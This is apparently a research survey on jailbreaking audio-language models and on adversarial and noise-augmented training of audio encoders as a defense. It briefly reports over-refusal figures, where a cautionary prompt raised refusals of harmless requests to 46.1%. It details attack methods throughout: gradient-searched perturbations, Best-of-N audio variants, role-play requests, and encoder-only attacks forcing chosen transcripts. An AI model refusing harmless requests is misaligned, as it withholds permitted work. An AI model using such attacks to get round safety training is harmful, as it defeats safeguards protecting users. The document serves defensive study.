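# Adversarial and Noise-Augmented Training of Audio Encoders Against Jailbreaks

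## How audio-language models hear speech and where their safety training sits

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Voice assistants that process spoken questions directly, without a separate speech recognizer, work this way. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Attackers have more options with sound than with text, because they can add hiss, echo or faint engineered noise to a sentence, or change its pitch, while keeping the same words. One defense is to train the model on altered audio so that it resists such attacks. Adversarial training uses alterations chosen to be as damaging as possible, while noise augmentation uses random ones. How much this training can help depends on which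 part of the model an attack disturbs and which part produces refusals.

### From waveform to answer

Most audio-language models have three parts: an audio encoder that turns sound into feature vectors, a small connector that reshapes those vectors, and a language backbone, an ordinary large language model that produces the answer. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, note that developers often train the encoder and the backbone separately, then join them and usually keep the encoder's parameters fixed from then on.

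At the usual 16,000 samples a second, a four-second recording of the question "How tall is Mount Fuji, and when did it last erupt?" is a list of 64,000 numbers, called the waveform. Software then converts the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram using a fixed calculation with no learned parameters. It cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 80 or 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low pitches than at high ones, roughly as human hearing is. Taking the logarithm of these energies gives the spectrogram, which has 400 columns for this recording, one per window.

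The spectrogram then enters the encoder, which in many models comes from Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. Builders of audio-language models keep Whisper's encoder and replace its decoder, which writes out the transcript, with their own backbone. They often choose the largest version, whose encoder has 32 layers and about 640 million parameters. The encoder's first layers halve the number of time steps, so the 400 columns become 200 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, one for every 20 milliseconds. The later layers use self-attention, which lets every time step draw on every other one in a 30-second stretch, so a disturbance in one part of the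 stretch can change the vectors everywhere else in it.

Radford and colleagues trained the original Whisper models without data augmentation, relying on the variety of the recordings to make them robust. They later used augmentation to train a second version of the largest model, including a method that masks parts of the spectrogram. Neither training recipe included noise computed to cause errors.

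Fifty vectors a second is far more than the backbone needs. At that rate, a half-hour recording would fill 90,000 positions in its input, according to *Voxtral* (2025), the technical report on two open models from the French company Mistral. Voxtral's connector merges every four vectors into one, which leaves 50 for the question about Mount Fuji. In Mistral's tests, merging by four gave slightly better answers to spoken questions than no merging, but merging by eight raised the error rate for French transcription by more than one percentage point. In the smaller Voxtral model, the connector has only 25 million parameters, compared with 640 million in the encoder and 3.6 billion in the backbone.

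The backbone receives the audio vectors in the same form as the vectors for written words. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, write the combined input as Z = [Eₐ ; Eₜ], the audio embeddings Eₐ followed by the text embeddings Eₜ. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with probability

P(y) = ∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, Z).

Everything the backbone gets from the sound passes through Eₐ. Some models output only text, while others, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, pass the text and the backbone's internal features to a second network that produces speech.

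The field now relies somewhat less on Whisper. *Qwen-Audio* (2023) describes the first model in Alibaba's series, which started from a Whisper encoder. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model with an encoder of about 0.6 billion parameters, which Alibaba trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder trained on twice as many hours. It produces 6.25 vectors a second, half the previous rate, so the Mount Fuji question would reach the backbone as 25 vectors. Findings about the robustness of Whisper's encoder may not hold for these newer ones.

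### Continuous features and discrete tokens

The vectors described so far are continuous, meaning each number can take any value, and a slight change in the sound produces some change in the vector. A speech tokenizer adds a rounding step. It replaces each feature vector with one of V reference vectors in a codebook (typically the nearest) and passes on only that vector's index, a whole number from 1 to V. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) compares tokens with continuous features on speech-understanding tasks, using 25 tokens of 13 bits each per second of speech, or 325 bits. Whisper's continuous output, stored at 16 bits per number, would take about a million bits per second. Models in that comparison trained on tokens in roughly a quarter of the time they took on continuous features.

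*Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) finds that continuous features consistently do better than discrete tokens, because rounding discards information about phonetics, emotion and the speaker's identity. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Meituan began training a large model with discrete tokens, then switched the input to continuous features in the fifth stage to recover fine acoustic detail. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that takes both kinds of input at once.

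A small perturbation always changes a continuous vector, but it changes a token only if it pushes the vector across the boundary to another code, which replaces the token entirely. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, accordingly judge that continuous features leave more room for attack, and that tokens may drop acoustic cues that matter for safety. Models that use tokens can still be attacked. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey by Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists an attack that searches directly for a harmful sequence of tokens and then synthesizes audio to match.

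### Three families of attack

Feng and colleagues sort attacks by where they enter the model. Sorting them by what the attacker changes is more useful for judging a defense in the encoder, and it gives three families. To illustrate all three, suppose a bookshop runs a voice assistant and has instructed it never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel.

An **optimized audio jailbreak** adds a perturbation, δ, computed to make the model comply. The attacker usually has a copy of the model, which makes this a white-box attack. They find δ by projected gradient descent, a search in many small steps along the model's gradient, and a limit ε keeps δ small. In the bookshop, a customer plays a recording of the ordinary question with a faint hiss over it that means nothing to a person, and the assistant begins, "Sure, the murderer is".

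A **random-augmentation attack** doesn't require a copy of the model. The attacker makes many versions of one request and submits them until one works. Best-of-N is the main example. The customer records the question once, then tries it faster, slower, at a higher pitch, with an echo and with traffic in the background, and gets the name on the 212th version.

A **semantic spoken attack** relies on the meaning of the words and does not alter the sound. Speaking clearly in a quiet room, the customer asks the assistant to play the detective in the final chapter and explain the case to the assembled guests.

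Feng and colleagues tested two forms of Best-of-N on ten open models. One edits the waveform, for instance its pitch, tempo or echo. The other resynthesizes the request with a different accent, emotion, age or language, and changing the language alters the words as well as the sound. With no defense in place, spoken harmful requests succeeded 7.1% of the time on average, the waveform edits 22.3%, the resynthesized versions 45.8%, and requests wrapped in a story 37.6%. The Best-of-N figures count a request as answered if any one version succeeds, so they partly reflect the number of tries. The comparison did not include optimized perturbations.

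### Measuring errors, attacks and refusals

Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. The rate depends on who or what judges the answers. Feng and colleagues used a language model, other researchers use a classifier built for the purpose, and some count an attack as successful only if the model gives the particular reply the attacker was aiming for. Small differences between rates from different studies therefore mean little.

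Much of the research on robust encoders does not measure jailbreaks at all. It measures transcription, with the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen lights off at ten", which is eight words, and the recognizer returns "turn the chicken lights off at ten tonight". It has deleted "please", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and inserted "tonight", so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can pass 100%. If the speaker says "stop" and the transcript reads "stop the car now", three insertions over one spoken word make 300%.

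Word error rate (WER) weights all words equally, so dropping "please" raises it as much as dropping "not". It also counts differences in style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardizing the text before scoring cut the WER by up to half on several datasets. More importantly for jailbreak defense, a low WER under attack shows only that a system still recognizes the words, and a model can recognize every word of a harmful request and then answer it.

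The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) gives the loudness of a perturbation relative to the speech, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the perturbation).

Power grows with the square of amplitude. If the typical amplitudes are 0.1 for the speech and 0.001 for the perturbation, the speech has 100 times the amplitude and 10,000 times the power, which is an SNR of 40 decibels. Making the perturbation's amplitude ten times larger lowers the SNR to 20 decibels. At 0 decibels, the speech and the perturbation are equally strong. A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation, so a defense that holds at 40 decibels may fail at 20.

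Finally, a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. In tests by Feng and colleagues, adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt cut the average success rate across plain harmful requests and the five attacks from 24.5% to 6.4%, but it raised over-refusal from 17.1% to 46.1%.

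### Where refusal sits

Audio-language models learn to refuse mainly during text training, before an audio encoder is attached. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) describes their refusal of spoken requests as carried over from text training and not reinforced by any safety training on audio. Later training can also rely on text. Mistral's engineers tuned Voxtral on pairs of answers ranked by a reward model that received a transcript instead of the audio, so nothing in the sound beyond the words could affect the ranking.

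Roh and colleagues also showed that a model can largely stop refusing harmful requests even when its encoder doesn't change. They froze Kimi-Audio's encoder and trained the rest of the model on harmless spoken questions. When they used the quarter of the questions whose wording was closest to harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. A random quarter raised it only to 5.4%, so 87.1% is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would see.

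*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Foo and Lee measured a refusal margin, which is how much more likely a model is to open with words like "Sorry" than with words like "Sure", on a logarithmic scale. They then found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, and erased it at one place at a time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin started at 6.85. Erasing the direction at layer 16 of the backbone's 28 lowered the margin by 7.10, while erasing the corresponding direction at the connector lowered it by only 0.013. A direction computed from written prompts alone worked almost as well on speech. Four other models showed the same broad pattern.

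The effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79 when more naturally worded harmless prompts replaced the templated ones. A lower margin also did not always change the answer. The erasure turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, but none in another model. Blanking the encoder's entire output lowered the margin by 4.7, so refusal does depend on that output. Foo and Lee therefore say they found where the margin depends on the direction, which may differ from where the model computes its refusal.

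An attacker can exploit that dependence by changing the features that come out of the encoder, without changing any of the model's weights. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly et al., 2025) tested two models with Whisper encoders, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, on 246 harmful questions. Attack success was 0% when the questions were given as text to the underlying language models, as clean speech, or as speech with random noise. An optimized perturbation raised it to 79% for Qwen2-Audio and 92% for LLaMA-Omni. The random-noise test used only one simple kind of noise, so it does not show that these models would withstand a Best-of-N attack.

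An audio jailbreak can succeed even when the encoder preserves the harmful request. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that in successful jailbreaks, a simple classifier can still identify harmful inputs from features in the backbone's middle and deep layers, but the model's tendency to begin a refusal stays near zero.

A more robust encoder would give the backbone nearly the same features for perturbed speech as for clean speech. That should restore refusal in the two models that Djanibekov and colleagues attacked, since both refused every harmful request in clean speech. It would probably help less where a model already answers some harmful requests in clean speech. It seems unlikely to help with the customer who asks for the detective's closing speech, because that recording contains no perturbation to remove. The central question is therefore how well a more robust encoder can defend against each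 of these attacks.

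## What an optimized perturbation does to the encoder

The attacker has computed the value of every sample in the hiss on the bookshop customer's recording, though the hiss sounds meaningless. A four-second recording has 64,000 samples, and changing each one by an inaudible amount can greatly alter the encoder's output if all the changes push the output in the same direction. Attackers usually find such changes with projected gradient descent (PGD).

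### How the search works

The attacker chooses a loss, L, a number that falls as the model's output approaches what the attacker wants. In a jailbreak, this is usually the cross-entropy of a particular reply, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The loss is 4.6 for a reply with a probability of 1 in 100, and 0.7 for a probability of 1 in 2. The attacker then computes the gradient of L, which is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each sample of the waveform increased slightly on its own. This calculation runs backward through the model, so it requires the model's weights.

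Each step of PGD updates the perturbation δ as follows:

δ ← Proj( δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ)) ),

where x is the clean recording. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every sample moves by the same small amount, α, in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection, Proj, then returns any entry of δ that has passed the limit ε to the nearest allowed value. With a step of 0.001 and a limit of 0.002, a sample can move up twice, but a third upward step leaves it at 0.002. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, because it changes as the recording changes.

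Adversarial training runs the same kind of search while the model learns, so its designers must also choose a limit on perturbation size. A model trained within that limit may fail on larger perturbations.

### A wrong transcript, a chosen transcript or a compliant answer

The choice of loss determines what the perturbation achieves. The easiest goal is to cause any transcription error, which the attacker does by raising the loss of the correct transcript. Forcing a specific transcript is harder. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tried both on Whisper. Causing errors took 200 steps, or about two minutes per recording for the medium-sized model. Producing the sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com" took up to 2,000 steps and about 25 minutes. The longer search worked on 14 of 17 recordings with the largest model, at an average SNR of 26.6 decibels. Its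 perturbations were much louder than those that caused ordinary errors, which had an SNR of 35 to 40 decibels.

A jailbreak attacker wants a compliant answer from the language backbone but generally targets only its opening words. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi et al., 2024) gives the example of a spoken request for a tutorial on robbing a bank, with the target "Sure, here is how to rob a bank". A model that has begun this way tends to continue with the instructions.

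A harmful request can remain recognizable after such an attack. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) transcribed its jailbreak recordings with Whisper, and the transcripts scored above 0.7 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1.

A perturbation can also add content that people do not hear. When Chen and colleagues replaced the spoken request with music, Qwen2-Audio still gave the harmful answer at least once in ten tries for 96% of requests, although they put no real limit on the size of δ. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) studied SALMONN, a model that combines Whisper's encoder with a second encoder for other sounds. The perturbations that best produced toxic text encoded toxic first-person speech that listeners could not perceive.

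### Success rates on undefended models

Peri and colleagues attacked four models they had built at Amazon from their own audio encoder and two open language models. Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud, which gave 360 recordings at two sampling rates. The success rates cover only the recordings that each model had handled safely before the attack. Each search stopped at the first harmful answer or after 100 steps of 0.00001, so no sample could move by more than 0.001 even without a projection. The amplitude of the speech was more than a thousand times that of the perturbation.

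In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) attacked three open models, including SpeechGPT, which rounds its features to discrete tokens. Rounding blocks the gradient, so they first found a harmful sequence of tokens and then fitted audio to it. They left the spoken request unaltered and appended the optimized audio, shaped to resemble a sound such as a car horn. A limit on how much each sample may change doesn't describe this attack, because the optimized audio is new.

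The table shows success rates on harmful requests for these attacks and the earlier one by Djanibekov and colleagues. In every case, the attacker had the model's weights.

| Source | Model | Harmful requests | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | Four in-house models | Up to 360 recordings | Unsafe, relevant answer, judged by a language model | 93.4% to 97.0% |
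| Djanibekov and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 246, in three voices | Affirmative reply | 79.5% |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | LLaMA-Omni | 246, in three voices | Affirmative reply | 91.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | SpeechGPT | 520 | Harmful answer, judged by a language model | 60.3% |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 520 | Harmful answer, judged by a language model | 88.4% |
| Kang and colleagues | LLaMA-Omni | 520 | Harmful answer, judged by a language model | 75.1% |
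| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 50 | Harmful answer in at least one of ten tries, judged by a classifier | 90.0% |

Chen and colleagues also attacked seven other models and report a success rate of at least 46% on each. In most of these attacks, they let δ be as large as the audio format permits. They also computed a single perturbation for many requests at once, with a limit of 0.02 on its size, and it worked at least 73% of the time on new requests to Qwen-Audio.

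The counts by Djanibekov and colleagues may be somewhat high, because both models sometimes gave the affirmative reply and then added a refusal. Studies also disagree about how often LLaMA-Omni gives harmful answers without any attack. Kang and colleagues found that it did so for 52.3% of requests in clean speech, while Djanibekov and colleagues found 0%, with different recordings and a different test of success. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, LLaMA-Omni would still answer about half of these requests even with a perfectly robust encoder.

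Success falls sharply when the attacker lacks the target's weights and has to compute the perturbation on another model. Such transfer attacks worked 0% to 19.5% of the time among the Amazon models, which shared training methods and data. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on eight open models and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, which answered none of the harmful requests. Kang and colleagues report near-perfect success against a speech version of GPT-4o, but they used a semantic spoken attack that reworded the requests. Optimized jailbreaks are therefore mainly a danger to models whose weights are public.

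### Attacking the encoder alone

A company can keep its language backbone secret and still use a public encoder such as Whisper's. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They synthesized a recording of a target sentence, passed it through the encoder of Qwen2-Audio and stored the resulting features. They searched for a single perturbation that would bring the encoder's output close to those features when added to any speech. The loss was one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over time steps. The search never used the backbone, so it needed half the memory of an attack on the full model and ran 3.7 times as fast.

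They computed one perturbation for each of three target sentences, using a collection of audiobook recordings, and tested them on 1,000 new recordings from each of three other collections. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the model's transcript matched the target exactly for an average of 92.6% of recordings when the target was "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data", and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen", where spellings such as "quinn" also counted as matches. Random noise with the same limit never produced any of the sentences.

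These figures measure how well the attack produced chosen transcripts. The experiment shows that whoever controls the encoder's output controls which words the backbone receives, whatever the person said. It doesn't show that an encoder-only attack can defeat refusal, because none of the target sentences was a harmful request that the model would normally refuse.

The perturbations may also have been easy to hear, although Ziv and colleagues call them subtle and support this with a spectrogram. Each sample could change by up to 0.02. If every sample changed by that much, and the speech had a typical amplitude of 0.1, the SNR would be only 14 decibels.

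### Why tolerance of random noise is a different property

Whisper copes well with ordinary noise but not with optimized perturbations. In tests by Olivier and Raj on 75 recordings, white noise as strong as the speech raised the largest model's word error rate (WER) from 1.6% to 32.6%. An optimized perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, with one ten-thousandth of the white noise's power, raised it to 34.1%.

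They also compared one of the smaller Whisper models with a recognizer of similar size trained on far less speech. Under white noise, Whisper's WER was much lower, at 52.0% against 89.1%. Under the optimized perturbation at 40 decibels, the two were nearly equal, at 61.5% and 63.2%. Whisper's large and varied training set had made it tolerant of noise but no harder to attack in this way.

Jailbreak measurements show a similar gap. Peri and colleagues added random noise to each recording three times and counted the attack as successful if any version worked, but the rate never passed 7.3% on their own Amazon models. Random noise did, however, jailbreak SpeechGPT on 20% to 22% of the requests it had previously handled safely, more often than perturbations computed on the Amazon models did.

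*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between optimized perturbations and random noise, measured by transcription errors. Its attack, T-SemAttack, looks for a perturbation that moves the features of several encoders away from their clean values at the same time. One of these encoders is HuBERT, which learned from speech without transcripts. HuBERT's word error rate (WER) reached 192.84% under the full perturbation, compared with 9.83% under Gaussian noise of equal energy. At half amplitude, the optimized perturbation still gave a WER of 59.05%.

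The reason is the very large number of directions in which a recording can change. For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where g is the gradient and d is the number of samples. Take the four-second recording again, with d = 64,000, and suppose that every entry of the gradient has size 0.05 and every sample moves by 0.001. Each product then has size 0.00005. An attacker who knows the gradient picks the direction of each change so that all 64,000 products lower the loss, by 3.2 in total. A reply that had a probability of 1% now has a probability of about 25%.

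With random noise of the same size, each direction is random, so most of the products cancel. Their sum is typically only as large as √64,000, or about 253, of them. The loss changes by about 0.013 and is as likely to rise as to fall. If it falls by that much, the probability of the reply goes from 1% to about 1.01%.

The random perturbation lies almost at right angles to the gradient, with a typical cosine of 1/√64,000, or 0.004. To match the optimized perturbation, the noise would need 253 times the amplitude, or 48 decibels more power. This estimate is rough because it treats the model as linear, but it is not far from the 40-decibel gap in the Whisper results. Repeating the draw helps little, since the best of 10,000 random perturbations would typically do only about four times as well as a single one. Best-of-N attacks can succeed because they make much larger changes to the recording.

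A second control by Zhang and colleagues fits this account. They shifted the optimized perturbation in time, which preserved its energy and mix of frequencies but misaligned it with the speech. HuBERT's WER fell to 13.92%.

Different encoders are also sensitive in partly the same directions. Zhang and colleagues extracted the single direction that the gradients of their encoders had most in common and attacked 30 recordings along it. HuBERT's WER was 155.02% under this attack, 191.64% under the full attack, and 26.38% under the full attack with the shared part removed. This helps explain why the perturbations also worked on systems that were not used to compute them. On one set of English recordings, they raised the WER of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe from 2.2% to 46.1% and that of Qwen2-Audio from 3.0% to 97.3%.

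Optimized jailbreaks transferred far less well to GPT-4o-Audio. This may be because pushing features away from their correct values is easier than steering an unknown model toward a particular answer. But T-SemAttack's perturbations are also loud, at an SNR of 16 to 18 decibels, and that could explain some of the difference.

### How the disturbance grows from layer to layer

Representation drift is the distance between an encoder's features for clean audio and for the same audio with a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues measured it by cosine similarity, where a lower value means more drift. In HuBERT, similarity fell from 0.881 at the input to 0.079 at the last layer, where the features bore little resemblance to the clean ones. In Whisper's encoder, the features in the early layers barely changed, and similarity was still 0.854 at the last layer.

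Whisper nevertheless made more errors than there were words, with a WER of 111.4% on recordings from the same collection. Content can therefore be lost even at a similarity of 0.854, and the same value can have different consequences in different encoders. Drift is most useful for comparing versions of one encoder, such as before and after robust training. Zhang and colleagues drew on these measurements to design ROSETok, a speech tokenizer trained to keep its features stable.

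These drift figures come from an attack on transcription, so they don't show whether drift in the encoder also causes jailbreaks. Djanibekov and colleagues provide evidence that it does, at least in Qwen2-Audio. They identified the encoder neurons whose activity changed most under a jailbreak perturbation and replaced that activity with the values from the clean recording. The model responded safely to 20.5% of the attacked recordings without this replacement, and to substantially more with it. Making the same replacement in the language backbone worked better and did less harm to ordinary answers. A deployed system would have no clean recording, so it would have to approximate one by removing noise from the audio it receives.

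## Adversarial training of speech recognizers such as Whisper

Adversarial training changes the model's weights so that perturbed audio has less effect on its output, instead of cleaning the audio. Researchers have mostly tried it on speech recognizers, where the correct output is a known transcript. These studies therefore report word error rates (WER), not jailbreak success rates.

### The objective and the training loop

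Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done their worst to each recording:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a recording, y its correct transcript, f_θ the recognizer and L the loss, which is low when the recognizer gives y a high probability. E is the average over the training recordings. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single audio sample, so the condition under the inner maximum keeps every sample within ε of its original value. The attacker chooses δ to reach the inner maximum, and the developer then chooses θ to minimize the average of the resulting losses.

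Each problem depends on the other, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Developers therefore alternate between them:

1. Take a small batch of recordings with their transcripts, such as "please turn the kitchen lights off at ten".
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for a harmful δ for each recording with projected gradient descent (PGD). The steps are those of a jailbreak search, except that they add the term α · sign(∇L) instead of subtracting it, because the aim here is to make the correct transcript less likely.
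3. Add δ to the recording but keep the original transcript as the target, even if the recognizer now writes "chicken" for "kitchen".
4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed recording, usually along with the loss on the clean one.
5. Move to the next batch and compute new perturbations against the updated weights.

Implementations differ mainly in the second step. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) uses the fast gradient sign method, a single step of full size, δ = ε · sign(∇L), which needs only one gradient per recording. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) takes seven smaller steps and draws the limit ε at random from 0.0001 to 0.02. It also starts from a recognizer that already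 works, because speech recognizers trained adversarially from scratch have trouble converging.

A one-step perturbation computed from the correct transcript can also reveal that transcript, so the model may learn to infer it from the perturbation instead of the speech. Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* by computing the perturbation from the recognizer's own transcript of the clean recording, including its mistakes.

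### What the inner maximum adds to the loss

The earlier estimate for small perturbations, ΔL ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, also shows what adversarial training does to the loss. Each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and its value is then ε|gᵢ|. Adding up these products gives

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε( |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d| ) = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

To this approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss rises around each recording. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. If the limit applies to the p-norm of δ, the penalty is ε‖g‖_q, where the q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm (1/p + 1/q = 1). Limiting the largest change (p = ∞) therefore penalizes the sum of the gradient's absolute values (q = 1), while limiting the perturbation's total energy (p = 2) penalizes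 the gradient's ordinary length (q = 2).

In the earlier example of a four-second recording, this penalty is 3.2. An attack that raises the loss by 3.2 cuts the probability of a correct transcript from 90% to about 4%. If training halves every entry of the gradient, the same attack raises the loss by 1.6 and cuts the probability to about 18%.

Random noise of the same size adds almost no such penalty, because most of its products cancel. A model trained only on random noise can therefore stay steep in the directions an attacker would use.

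The approximation becomes less accurate as ε grows, because the gradient changes with distance from the original recording. Training can also make the loss flat near the training recordings while leaving it steep a little further out. A one-step search would miss the steep region, which is one reason to take several steps in training and many more in testing.

### Choosing the size limit

A fixed ε is much easier to hear in a whisper than in a shout. Nafez and colleagues therefore set the limit for each recording from its own loudness, so that the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) never falls below 27 decibels:

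ε = √( P / 10^(27/10) ),

where P is the average power of the speech. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, its power is 0.01. The denominator is about 501, so ε² is about 0.00002 and ε is about 0.0045. Speech at half that amplitude gets half the limit. If every sample moves by the full ε, the SNR is exactly 27 decibels, and if some move less, it is higher.

Speech with these perturbations stayed almost fully intelligible by automatic measures, though a listener might notice a steady, faint hiss in the pauses. Nafez and colleagues allowed a louder perturbation of 22 decibels during training, or an ε of about 0.0079 for the same speech. Nobody has to listen to the training audio, and the larger limit partly makes up for searching for only ten steps.

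Perturbation limits differ widely between studies. For speech at an amplitude of 0.1, the jailbreaks by Peri and colleagues stayed within a limit equivalent to 40 decibels, while Joshi and colleagues ran their main test at ε = 0.01, which is 20 decibels. A defense that holds at 27 decibels therefore withstands perturbations about 4.5 times as large as the limit for those jailbreaks, although attacks on transcription have a different aim.

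### From natural noise to deliberate attacks

Adversarial training for speech began as a way to cope with ordinary noise. Sun and colleagues trained a recognizer on Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with added noise and different microphones. They perturbed the spectral features, not the waveform, and tested on natural recordings without any attack. Adversarial training lowered average WER from 11.05% to 9.49%, and from 18.11% to 14.75% on the hardest recordings, which had both noise and a change of microphone. They also compared adversarial perturbations with random ones. A recognizer that learned partly from a second model's outputs on clean speech had a WER of 9.70%. Adding perturbations with random signs lowered it to 9.48%, while adversarial perturbations of the same size lowered it to 8.50%.

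Kürzinger and colleagues then tested adversarial training against attacks, using recorded talks. They added perturbed copies to 5% of training batches, and only in the second half of training. Under a one-step attack on the features, WER was 89.9% for a standard recognizer and 56.8% for the adversarially trained one. Under loud white noise, it was 68.3% and 65.0%, so nearly all of the benefit was against optimized perturbations. The adversarially trained recognizer also had a different design, with about a quarter as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training.

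Joshi and colleagues used a harder test. The attacker knew the recognizer's weights and everything about the defense, and took 500 steps to push the transcript toward a chosen phrase. On 100 audiobook recordings with ε = 0.01, the word error rate (WER) against the true words was 97.8% with no defense and 68.8% after adversarial fine-tuning of the recognizer. The fine-tuned recognizer's WER was only 40.4% under a seven-step attack, the kind it had trained on, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defense look much better than it was.

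The paper's best defense left the recognizer unchanged and put a denoiser, a smaller network meant to remove the perturbation, in front of it. Without adversarial fine-tuning, the denoiser hardly helped, and WER stayed at 94.1%, because the attacker could compute gradients through both networks. Running the adversarial loop on both networks together but updating only the denoiser's weights lowered WER to 25.4%. Updating both networks gave 62.4%. All the defended versions also added faint random noise to the input. At ε = 0.1, where the perturbation is as strong as speech with an amplitude of 0.1, the best defense still had a WER of 82.8%.

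Keeping the recognizer frozen is attractive for audio-language models because the language backbone is trained on one particular encoder's features, and a separate denoiser would leave that encoder unchanged. The experiment did not include a language backbone, so this benefit is untested.

### Adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, provide the clearest figures for Whisper itself. They compared the standard Whisper-small with four adversarially trained versions on 999 English audiobook recordings. They name the four training methods without giving recipes, so the details have to come from the names and from the earlier work they cite:

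- Cross-entropy training is the standard loop, with the negative log-probability of the correct transcript as the loss.
- Decoding-trajectory training presumably applies the loss along the sequence of words that the decoder actually produces. An early mistake can throw off everything after it, because Whisper's decoder chooses each word partly from the ones it has already written.
- Dynamic margin weighting draws on work with image classifiers that gives more weight to examples the model nearly gets wrong. The margin is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the strongest wrong one.
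- Translation-invariant training draws on an image attack that averages the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the picture. The perturbation then depends less on exact alignment. In audio, the shift would presumably be in time.

The table shows WER, in percent, under five attacks. Momentum PGD (MI-FGSM) carries part of each step's direction into the next. Variance-tuned PGD (VMI-FGSM) also samples the gradient at nearby points, which makes the perturbation less specific to one model. Muting Whisper puts the same 0.64-second sound at the start of every recording to make the model stop transcribing immediately. SlothSpeech is designed to maximize the recognizer's computation.

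| Attack | Undefended | Cross-entropy | Decoding trajectory | Margin weighting | Translation-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 | 8.13 | 9.61 | 9.80 |
| Momentum PGD | 77.65 | 16.20 | 16.98 | 16.86 | 16.85 |
| Variance-tuned PGD | 78.84 | 30.29 | 30.91 | 34.48 | 39.14 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52 | 6.11 | 6.09 | 5.94 | 6.04 |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50 | 9.38 | 8.71 | 9.26 | 9.38 |

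All four trained versions have a WER just under 6% on clean speech, and they almost entirely block the Muting Whisper attack. They also resist plain PGD well at ε = 0.02, a limit that allows loud perturbations. The training methods perform similarly except under variance-tuned PGD, where the standard loop does best. The pattern is the same for Mandarin recordings, although Liao and colleagues measured errors there by character instead of by word.

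These figures are limited evidence of robustness, because Liao and colleagues computed every perturbation on an undefended Whisper-small and then played the same audio to the adversarially trained versions, without using those models' gradients. A low WER could mean that training flattened the loss around each recording. It could also mean that training only changed the directions in which the loss is steep, in which case a perturbation computed on the new weights would raise the WER again.

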